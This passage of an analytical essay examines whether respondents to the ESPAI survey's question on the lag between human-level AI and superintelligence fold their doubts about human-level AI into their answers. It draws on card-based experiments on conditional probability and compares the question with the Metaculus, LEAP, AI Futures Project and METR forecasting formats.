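The ESPAI data are easier to get. AI Impacts has released anonymised answers for 2022 and 2023, and its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* encourages readers to analyse them and share the results. Adamczewski's code for the 2023 data is also public, and anyone can use it to run their own analysis, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. A search found no published comparison of doubters' lag answers with other respondents' answers, for either ESPAI or the 2012–13 survey.

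The 2023 data would allow only a weak test. Of the roughly 190 people who answered the lag question and were also asked for an HLMI date, about half named years and so could write "never". If doubters were as common in that half as in 2012–13, it would include about sixteen of them, and a gap of up to 19 points could be due to chance. Answers from the people who gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years don't help much, because a low figure for 40 years could mean either "never" or "later".

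In 2022, AI Impacts also invited people who had taken the 2016 survey and asked them the same questions again, so some researchers should have answered the lag question twice. Comparing their answers could provide another test. If a person who had become surer of HLMI also raised her two-year and thirty-year lag answers by the same proportion, a likely explanation would be that she had folded her doubts about HLMI into those answers. If her lag answers didn't change, she had probably accepted the assumption both times. Comparing each person only with her earlier self would avoid confusing doubters with lifelong pessimists, but there may be too few such people to tell a pattern from noise.

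## What experiments show about answering under an assumption

Nobody can tell from a survey what a respondent would have answered if she had fully accepted the assumption of HLMI. Psychologists avoid this difficulty by asking about packs of cards and telling participants what is in the pack. The psychologists then know the right answer and can often work out which mistake led to a wrong one.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an influential account of how to answer under an assumption in a 1929 footnote. *The probability of conditionals* (López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird, 2021) quotes it in full. Ramsey wrote that two people arguing about "if p, then q" who are unsure of p add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and then argue about q. If someone is certain that p is false, the question "ceases to mean anything" for that person, except as a question about what follows from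 certain laws or hypotheses. Bishop, who answered "zero" because he couldn't imagine HLMI, was more or less in this position.

### Packs of cards

*Conditionals and conditional probability* (Evans, Handley and Over, 2003) reports three experiments in which people judged the probability of "if" sentences. One pack of cards had 1 yellow circle, 4 yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds, and the sentence was "If the card is yellow then it has a circle printed on it".

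Five cards are yellow and one of those has a circle, so the conditional probability is 1 in 5, or 20%. The joint probability, that a card is yellow and has a circle, is 1 in 37, or about 3%. Under the reading from formal logic, the sentence is true of every card except the four yellow diamonds, so its probability is 33 in 37, or 89%. The results ruled out this last reading. Half of the participants used the conditional probability, and most of the others used the joint probability.

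The chance that the card is yellow is 5 in 37, and multiplying it by 1 in 5 gives a joint probability of 1 in 37. Anyone who gives that as the answer makes the same mistake as a survey respondent who includes doubt about the assumption in their estimate.

Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003) described packs of 2,000 cards, each card showing an A or a B in red or blue. One pack had 900 red As and 100 blue As, and another had 90 red As and 10 blue As. The conditional probability that an A is red is 90% in both packs, but the joint probability that a card is a red A falls from 45% to 4.5%. A person who sets aside the cards without an A should therefore give the same answer for both packs.

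They gave the task to 61 high school students on paper and to 2,255 people online. In both groups, the answers depended mainly on the proportion of As that were red, though they also rose a little when red As were more common in the whole pack. Online, 52% of participants gave exactly the same probability for "If a card has an A, then it is red" as they had for the conditional probability, that is, how likely a card with an A was to be red. Another 10% gave the same probability as they had for a card being a red A. According to López-Astorga and colleagues, only 23% of the students gave the conditional probability.

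Some of the remaining answers may have been more reasonable than they seem. Oberauer and Wilhelm asked how likely the sentence was to be true of ten cards drawn at random. In the pack with 900 red As, each card has a 5% chance of being a blue A, so the chance of drawing ten cards without one is about 60%. A careful participant could have given that figure, which is neither the conditional nor the joint probability.

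Another experiment that López-Astorga and colleagues review used three cards, numbered 3, 6 and 8. Paolo takes two of them, and Vittorio says that if Paolo has the 8, then he has the 3. The probability that Paolo has the 3 given that he has the 8 (the conditional probability) is 1 in 2, and the probability that he has both (the joint probability) is 1 in 3. Half of the participants gave the joint probability and 42% gave the conditional one.

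The experimenters attributed the claim to Vittorio because, when they asked for "the probability that if Paolo has the 8 then he has the 3", people thinking aloud immediately turned this into a different question, "If Paolo has the 8, what is the probability that he has the 3?" That version is much closer to the lag question, which also states the assumption and then asks for a probability.

People can also change their approach with practice. In a dice experiment from the same review, about 40% of answers matched the conditional probability at the start, and most of the others were joint probabilities. By the end, about 80% matched the conditional probability. People gave the joint answers faster. López-Astorga and colleagues explain this with a theory they helped develop, in which people first intuitively picture only the case where both halves of an "if" sentence are true. People then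 compare that case with everything that could happen, which gives the joint probability. To reach the conditional probability, they have to compare it only with cases where the first half is true, which takes more effort.

### People who multiply

Most of these experiments show only the final figure people gave. In *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, Nakamura, Shao and colleagues (2018) also asked people to write down their calculation. They showed 175 Chinese and 197 Japanese students seven chips: three black squares, one white square, two black circles and one white circle. Some students judged the sentence "If the chip is square, then it is black", and others judged a bet of 100 yen on the same sentence. The table compares these students with participants in an earlier French study.

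| Answer | French, sentence | Chinese, sentence | Japanese, sentence | French, bet | Chinese, bet | Japanese, bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability (3/4) | 69% | 51% | 62% | 61% | 37% | 36% |
| Joint probability (3/7), by simple counting | 14% | 7% | 8% | 16% | 9% | 18% |
| Joint probability (3/7), allowing for the chance of a square | 0% | 15% | 16% | 2% | 25% | 30% |

Some of the people in the last row wrote 4/7 × 3/4 = 3/7, multiplying the conditional probability, 3/4, by the chance that the chip was square. This is the closest result in the experiments to a respondent who thinks "75% if HLMI exists, but HLMI is only 60% likely" and writes 45%.

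For the bet, though, 3/7 is arguably correct, because the question was how likely Ms. X was to win, and she wins only if the chip is square and black. Others in the last row gave her a 3/7 chance of winning and a 1/7 chance of losing. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people whose figures don't add up to 100% may be more tolerant of contradictions. A simpler explanation is that these students left the other 3/7 for round chips, when nobody wins or loses. This answer was more common in the bet version, so at least some of the multiplying probably came from how people understood the question rather than from poor reasoning.

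### Events that might really happen

Possible futures can't be counted like cards in a pack, and people seem to handle "if" sentences about real events better than ones about cards. In *The probability of causal conditionals*, Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2007) used sentences such as one about whether sales of Adidas football boots would rise if more stars wore them. The conditional probability was by far the best predictor of people's answers. Nakamura and colleagues go further, writing that joint answers are "not found at all" for everyday sentences, such as one about Hamburg flooding if global warming continues.

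"Not at all" is probably too strong. López-Astorga and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from an experiment with sentences like "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". Of each person's three answers, an average of 1.9 were closer to that person's conditional probability and 1.1 to the joint probability. But an answer closer to the joint probability doesn't prove that the person calculated it. If a participant's conditional probability is 50% and her joint probability is 20%, an answer of 30% counts as closer to the joint one, even if she was only inconsistent.

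In the experiment most like the lag question, reported in *Naive Probability*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014) explicitly told participants what to assume. They asked 43 people for the chance of a substantial decrease in terrorism within ten years, "assuming that a nuclear weapon will be used in a terrorist attack". The experiment used twelve pairs of events, and participants also estimated the chance of each event without any assumption.

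On 63% of trials, people's answers fitted a shortcut. They seemed to start with the chance of the second event without the assumption, then raise or lower it by about 12.5 percentage points, depending on whether they thought the first event made the second more or less likely. Answers fitted the correct formula on 41% of trials. Some answers fitted both, because the shortcut sometimes gives a reasonable result.

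This shortcut would affect doubters' lag answers most. Anna, who gave HLMI an 80% chance and superintelligence a 50% chance of following within thirty years, has a joint probability of 40%. If she started there and added 12.5 points, she would write about 53%, close to her real view. Her colleague who gave HLMI a 30% chance has a joint probability of only 15%. The same shortcut would take him to about 28%, when he should write 50%, because he would have adjusted far too little for the assumption.

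The average answers may also reflect doubt about the assumed event. For half of the pairs, an earlier group had judged that the first event made the second more likely, so assuming the first should have raised estimates for the second. Instead, the average estimate was 39% with the assumption and 43% without it. Participants gave the first event an average chance of 42%, so some may have lowered their estimates for the second because they thought the first was unlikely. Khemlani and colleagues suggest instead that participants disagreed with the earlier group about how the events were connected, which would explain the result equally well.

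### Do the figures fit together?

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* gives a simple example of an incoherent set, in which p has a 90% chance, q has an 80% chance given p, and q has a 70% chance overall. The first two probabilities imply a 72% chance that both p and q are true, so the chance of q can't be as low as 70%.

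People often break these rules. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012) asked 39 online workers to estimate the chance of each of two possible real-world events and the chance of both happening. On average, they gave the United States a 15% chance of opening its borders to everyone, a 46% chance of making English its official language and a 26% chance of doing both. These answers are inconsistent, because doing both can't be more likely than opening the borders. Participants had apparently taken a rough average of the two chances. Their answers broke the rules on 56% of trials, and every participant broke them at least once.

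In the 2014 experiment, where people gave a conditional probability instead of a joint one, the rate of incoherence was only 24%. This doesn't necessarily mean they found conditional probabilities easier. López-Astorga and colleagues point out that random answers would be incoherent about five times in six for the joint probability, but only half the time for the conditional one. Participants did better than random in both experiments.

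Asking people for all the figures helps a little, at least if they judge each event separately before judging both together. In the 2012 experiment, 51% of the sets were incoherent in that order, compared with 62% when people judged both events together first. Telling people what the total must be helps much more. López-Astorga and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave probabilities for four combinations that couldn't occur together, and the average total was 207%. When the experimenters told people that the figures had to add up to 100%, the figures did, but people still ranked the combinations in the same order.

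Coherent answers alone wouldn't show that a respondent had accepted the assumption of HLMI. Suppose she gives HLMI a 60% chance and thinks that, if it arrives, superintelligence has a 75% chance of following within thirty years. Asked for the second number, she mistakenly writes 45%, the chance that both happen. If the survey also asks for the chance of both, she may write 45% again, which exposes the mistake because her first two answers imply 60% of 45%, or 27%. But if she remembers the multiplication rule and writes 27%, her three answers are coherent and don't reveal the mistake.

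### Refusing the assumption

Some people understand an assumption and still won't reason from it. For example, when people read that the environment will be safer if Britain builds more nuclear power plants, and that Britain will build more, many deny that the environment will be safer, although this follows from the two statements. They are more likely to accept the conclusion if the instructions tell them to assume that both statements are true. *General aptitude and the assumption of truth in deductively rational reasoning* reports that people of higher general ability more consistently treat a statement as true for the sake of argument, even without such an instruction.

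Economists meet the same problem when they ask what people would pay for something that isn't for sale, such as a cleaner lake. One respondent writes zero because she doesn't care about the lake, and another because he doesn't believe the clean-up would work or objects to the tax that would fund it. Economists call the second case scenario rejection, and they often detect it by asking people who write zero for their reason. This identifies those who rejected the scenario but doesn't reveal what they would have paid if they had accepted it.

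A similar follow-up to the lag question could have distinguished Bishop's zero from the zero of someone who expects AI to stall at human level. But most respondents whose answers factor in the chance that HLMI never exists wouldn't write zero, so researchers would have to ask everyone whether their figure allowed for that chance.

### From cards to AI researchers

The share of people giving the joint probability ranged from 10% in Oberauer and Wilhelm's online experiment to 50% for Paolo's three cards. Since the share varies that much between two simple card problems, neither figure is a useful estimate of the share of researchers who would give the joint probability when answering a question about AI.

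The wording of the lag question should make people less likely to mix doubt about the assumption into their answers than in most of the card experiments. Respondents read "assume that HLMI will exist" and then give a probability, so they don't have to work out what it means for an "if" sentence to be probable. Oberauer and Wilhelm's participants gave lower and more variable answers about the "if" sentence than when asked directly about the same cards. Asking directly didn't fully solve the problem, though, because even those answers rose slightly when red As were more common in the pack, which surprised Oberauer and Wilhelm.

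The experiments' participants also differed from the survey's respondents. Most were students or online volunteers, while many AI researchers use conditional probabilities in their work. Evans, Handley and colleagues, in *Thinking about conditionals*, gave 120 people three tasks to test whether how people judge "if" sentences is linked to intelligence. According to Nakamura and colleagues, studies of such differences have found higher cognitive ability among people who give the conditional probability. HLMI is also a reason to expect superintelligence, which should help respondents answer this way. López-Astorga and colleagues report that answers match the conditional probability best when a story makes the first event a reason to expect the second.

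Other differences could make folding in more common. People in the dice experiment improved over many trials, but a survey respondent sees the lag question once. If she is in a hurry, she may think of the joint answer first. In the 2012–13 survey, she had also just said when she expected HLMI, if ever, so her doubts were fresh.

She may also care about the assumption, whereas nobody cares whether a card is yellow. A researcher who has argued for years that HLMI is impossible may understand the instruction and still write a low number, because she doesn't want to give a high figure that somebody could quote as support for superintelligence.

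Perhaps the most important difference is how likely people think the assumed event is. In Evans and colleagues' experiments, participants tended to rate the "if" sentence as less probable when its first half was less probable, even though that shouldn't affect the rating. López-Astorga and colleagues also cite later work in which answers seem to match the conditional probability only when the first half is reasonably likely. The risk is therefore greatest for respondents who strongly doubt that HLMI will arrive.

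For researchers who think HLMI is likely, the question's explicit wording and their training probably outweigh the effects of hurry and lack of practice. This may not be true of strong doubters, so a low answer to the lag question from one of them is weak evidence that she expects slow progress after HLMI.

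## How other ways of asking compare

The lag question is difficult for people who strongly doubt that HLMI will exist, because they must use a single answer to express both that doubt and their view of how fast AI would improve after HLMI. Other forecasting projects separate these opinions or avoid assuming that HLMI will exist, but each approach has its own problems.

### Asking for a number of months

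Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy. One of its users, casens (2021), asked how long after the first "weak" AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive, in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. Forecasters answer with a probability curve that runs from less than a day to more than 600 months.

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 28.1 months, based on 357 forecasters. Their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of less than 8.5 months and a 25% chance of more than 117 months, or almost ten years. So these forecasters gave superintelligence nearly a 50% chance of arriving within about two years of weak AGI, while the median ESPAI respondent gave it a 10% chance within two years of HLMI.

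Most of that contrast probably comes from the choice of milestones. Weak AGI is a single system that passes a set of tests a typical college-educated person could pass, including a kind of Turing test. Superintelligent AI, in this question, can do anything people could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, from professional sport to Nobel-level science, or can learn to do so within seven days. That is close to ESPAI's definition of HLMI, except that the machines needn't be cheap. The Metaculus period therefore ends roughly where the ESPAI lag begins, and the 28 months mostly measure progress up to human level on every task.

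Fixing the human standard at 2021 is a good idea that the surveys could copy. The standard would then stay the same even if people got better tools, which was Sutton's worry, or new professions appeared, which was Pfeifer's.

Metaculus forecasts also depend on the end point. In October 2025, the forecast was 32.6 months for superintelligent AI but 22.4 months for a "superintelligent oracle", which usually means a system that only answers questions.

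The question closes in 2150 and should resolve in 2200, but Metaculus shows no rule for what happens if weak AGI never arrives. It would presumably have to annul the question, because there would be no date to count from. Forecasters would then get no score, so they have no reason to let doubt about weak AGI affect their answers. A conditional forecast ought to work this way, although a score that may not come until 2200 is a weak incentive.

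If weak AGI arrives but superintelligence doesn't follow, the right answer is "more than 600 months". In July 2025 that option had 12.1% of the probability. It covers both "never" and "in sixty years", but ESPAI has no information about what respondents expect after year thirty.

It is also harder for a respondent to mistakenly include her doubt about HLMI in a duration. If she gives HLMI a 60% chance, she can multiply a percentage answer by 60%, but multiplying 28 months by 60% makes no sense. To express her doubt, she would have to move probability above 600 months, and she would be more likely to notice the mistake.

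The Metaculus lag has moved more than ESPAI's. The forecast on casens's question was 42.2 months in November 2024 and had fallen by almost ten months by October 2025, while the expected date of weak AGI stayed within a week of 1 October 2027. By June 2026 the expected date had moved to June 2028, and a few months later it was September 2027. Some of this movement is noise, since the lag had dropped to 29.9 months in July 2025 before rising again, and new forecasters kept joining.

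### Fixing the years or fixing the probabilities

In 2023, the forecast time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents don't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues found that giving respondents fixed years led to later dates in all three rounds, for other forecasts as well as HLMI.

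Each respondent saw one format for all the date questions. But the lag question used only fixed years, so half of the respondents had to switch from naming years to giving probabilities when they reached it.

If the format had the same effect on lags as on HLMI dates, fixing the probabilities would cut the median lag fitted earlier to the 2023 answers from 19–24 years to about 10–12. Nobody has tested this. The effect could easily be smaller or larger, because the shortest period in the lag question is only two years and nobody knows why the two formats give such different HLMI dates.

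One possible reason is that people asked for the chance within a fixed period start from a low figure and raise it too little. People asked for the year when the chance reaches 10% have to accept that it gets that high, and may then name a year that feels near.

Fixing the probabilities has its own drawback. A respondent who thinks there is a 40% chance that superintelligence never follows HLMI can name a year for 10% and for 50%, but for 90% she can only write "never". The reader then can't tell whether she thinks the chance that it ever follows is 60% or 85%.

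### Whether first, then when

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting general events, and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

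Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also answered 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The years are conditional, and a reader who overlooks that will think the experts expect AGI sooner than they do. If we treat the medians as one person's views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It passes 50% around 2057 and reaches 60% in 2065. Readers can make this correction because the 80% comes from a separate question on the form, but they can't make it with the ESPAI lag answers.

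The other 20% includes doubt about AGI, the chance that AGI arrives after 2100, and the chance that it exists while half the panel denies it. A panelist who is 90% sure of AGI but expects her colleagues to be reluctant to acknowledge it might reasonably answer 80%.

The institute words questions this way so that it can score them later, but the method had already caused problems in an earlier LEAP question. That question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misread it because it was long and complicated and nothing reminded them what they were estimating. The LEAP team corrected its report's description of the question but maintained that the main findings stood. The critic suggested asking directly how likely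 each level of progress is and adding separate questions for scoring.

The definition of AGI is also unclear. In the main text, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is much harder.

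On the main text's definition, AGI should come before HLMI, which includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. Yet LEAP's experts put AGI in 2050, even assuming it comes this century, three years later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI. The panels differ, and waiting for a majority to agree adds some delay. Both groups may also have paid little attention to the details.

LEAP's question covers only AGI, so it doesn't measure a lag. But a survey could use the same form twice, first asking whether HLMI will exist by 2100 and, if so, when, then asking whether superintelligence will follow and, if so, how long after. Respondents could record their doubt about HLMI before estimating the lag, which might make them less inclined to let that doubt affect their estimate.

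### A plain date for superintelligence

Etzioni's 2016 survey was an early example of asking directly when superintelligence will arrive. Many of the latest dates come from individuals and small groups who changed their forecasts in November 2026, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) rounded up such changes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

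Larger groups have mostly given dates for human-level AI instead. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 survey of 413 forecasters, whose median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

A date is easy to understand and can eventually be checked. If there is no superintelligence at the end of 2030, Patel was wrong. But Sentinel's three-year move is ambiguous in the same way as Anna's and Carla's shared date, because it could reflect an earlier arrival of human-level AI, faster progress afterwards or both.

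People also repeat forecast dates without their definitions. Croxton's headline has "superintelligent AI" arriving as soon as next year, while Sentinel's forecast is for "superhuman AI", and the two terms may not mean the same thing.

Forecasts also lose their uncertainty as people repeat them. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), became known for the year in its title. Seven months later they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The two are consistent because a long tail of later years puts a forecast's median after its most likely year.

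### A chain of milestones

The AI Futures Project, which published that scenario, gives dates for several steps on the way to superintelligence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it is close to HLMI.

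The group has revised these dates several times in 2026. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all the authors thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

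In that last update, Lifland and colleagues compared several methods. When they ran their model only with settings that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Extending the trend in how much researchers say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The fastest of their August forecasts had given a less than 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong, so its precise dates deserve less trust than the direction of the change.

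Forecasts for two linked milestones can show something about the gap between them. Suppose one of the authors gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 75% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance. TED-AI would also be better than people at AI research, so it shouldn't come first. She must then think TED-AI has a two-in-three chance (50/75) of arriving before 2028 if the researcher does. That figure would be 50% if she were certain the researcher would arrive in time, and any doubt about that raises it. All the authors therefore gave at least a 35% chance to a gap of about a year or less, assuming the researcher arrives before 2028.

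That gap still comes before superintelligence. The group's closest equivalent to an answer about the lag is Lifland's earlier forecast of a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding, but that milestone comes well before HLMI.

The chain also shows which parts of a forecast changed, whereas a single date for superintelligence would show only that it was expected later. *AI 2027* had full automation of coding and superintelligence both arriving in 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They calculated that at 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That puts automated coding most of a year later and lengthens the gap from about one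 year to a year and a half.

Forecasters can also find out which step they disagree about. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter had felt closer to Kokotajlo on automated coding and to Eli Lifland on superintelligence, but withdrew this after going through the numbers and admitted that these views weren't very stable. Someone who follows the subject closely enough to have a median for each step could still misjudge their own opinion, so a busy researcher's chain of five dates might contain a lot of guesswork.

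The definitions are vivid but hard to check. A company is unlikely to fire all its researchers as a test, so people will have to judge from the outside what it would prefer. The numbers come from a few authors who share a model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among people working independently.

### Describing the assumed situation in detail

ESPAI respondents get a short definition of HLMI and must make their own assumptions about the rest of the world. In August 2025, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study that stated those assumptions explicitly. Eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters considered situations such as AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects.

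They then gave the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, meaning that "effective compute" would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute combines hardware with algorithms, so doubling the computing power and halving the amount algorithms need counts as a fourfold increase.

Without any assumption, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Assuming success on the month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%.

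The superforecasters' figure more than doubled, so at least some of them took the assumption seriously. The experts' figure hardly moved, which could mean they ignored the assumption. But they thought the acceleration more likely than not when asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, so they clearly could answer under an assumption. This comparison is possible because the same people also answered without an assumption, while ESPAI has no figure for superintelligence without one.

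Asking people to assume something they already believe makes little difference to their answers. Both groups expected to learn little from AI beating human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected that to happen by 2027. Likewise, the lag question's assumption of HLMI makes little difference to a researcher who is already sure of HLMI.

Careful wording didn't remove the ambiguity. The experts' explanations show that they generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. The medians could also have been quite different with another group, since there were 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

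A detailed question can also give respondents too much information. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, illustrates the problem with an election. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue, so a forecast of the economy "if the opposition wins" will be gloomy even if the opposition's policies do no harm. Similarly, someone who assumes that AI matches top researchers by 2027 can infer that progress has been fast. She should then expect more progress before 2029, even if the automated researchers contribute nothing. The lag question has less of this problem because it assumes only that HLMI arrives "at some point", which could be in any decade.

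Descriptions can also anchor people. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that even the slowest of LEAP's three scenarios for 2030 describes something close to AGI. Panelists who expected much less had no scenario that matched their view, and reading the three descriptions may have made rapid progress seem more normal to everyone else.

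### What each format costs

| Format | What the respondent has to do | Main ambiguity | Likely anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag question (ESPAI) | Give two percentages | Whether the answer includes doubt about HLMI | Two years and thirty years |
| Duration (Metaculus) | Draw a probability curve | When each milestone counts as reached | A scale that ends at 600 months |
| Whether, then when (LEAP) | Give a probability, then years | AGI itself or the panel's agreement about it | The year 2100 |
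| Direct date | Name a year | Slow arrival or slow progress afterwards | Other people's published dates |
| Linked milestones (AI Futures Project) | Learn several definitions and date each one | What a company would prefer to do | The date given for the first milestone |
| Detailed assumption (METR) | Read a description, then give a percentage for each situation | What else the situation implies | The description itself |

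The length of a question affects who answers it. Few of the researchers ESPAI contacts would read through definitions like METR's, and those who did would probably be the most interested in forecasting. The effects of the anchors are mostly guesses, since only the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities has had a large randomised test, and that test used questions about dates.

### The case for keeping the lag question

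None of the alternatives has surveyed a broad sample of AI researchers about the lag between human-level AI and superintelligence. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, LEAP's question covers progress only up to AGI, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts reflect the views of its own staff. ESPAI's broad sample matters more than elegant wording for finding out what AI researchers in general think about progress after HLMI.

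AI Impacts has also asked the question in almost the same words since 2016. A flawed question can still measure change if the flaw stays the same size. If doubt had led respondents in each round to lower their answers by a fifth, the level would be wrong, but a rise from one round to the next would still be real. This fails if the doubt shrinks, as it may have since 2023, because answers would then rise even if nobody had changed their mind about the lag. AI Impacts could find that HLMI moved thirteen years closer while the median lag stayed the same only because it had barely changed the wording.

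LEAP can better track how individuals' forecasts change because it surveys the same people repeatedly, while ESPAI mostly compares different samples. In LEAP's eighth wave, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast about AI's impact on society that they had made the previous summer, and 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale. But LEAP began in 2025, so it has no record of what its panelists thought before ChatGPT.

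The question becomes more useful as HLMI gets closer. If HLMI is forty years away, give or take twenty, the date of superintelligence depends mostly on when HLMI arrives. For someone who expects HLMI in 2028, nearly all the uncertainty is about the lag between HLMI and superintelligence, which is also the time governments and companies would have to react.

AI Impacts could keep the old wording and test a new one beside it. About 880 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 answered one of the three questions about an intelligence explosion, so roughly 1,900 answered none. The survey could ask a few hundred such respondents for the chance that HLMI will ever exist, and then for the number of years after HLMI by which superintelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It would collect fewer answers on some other topic, but the series of answers to the old question would continue.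 To learn which change had affected the answers, AI Impacts would need another group to give the chance of HLMI first and then answer the old lag question.
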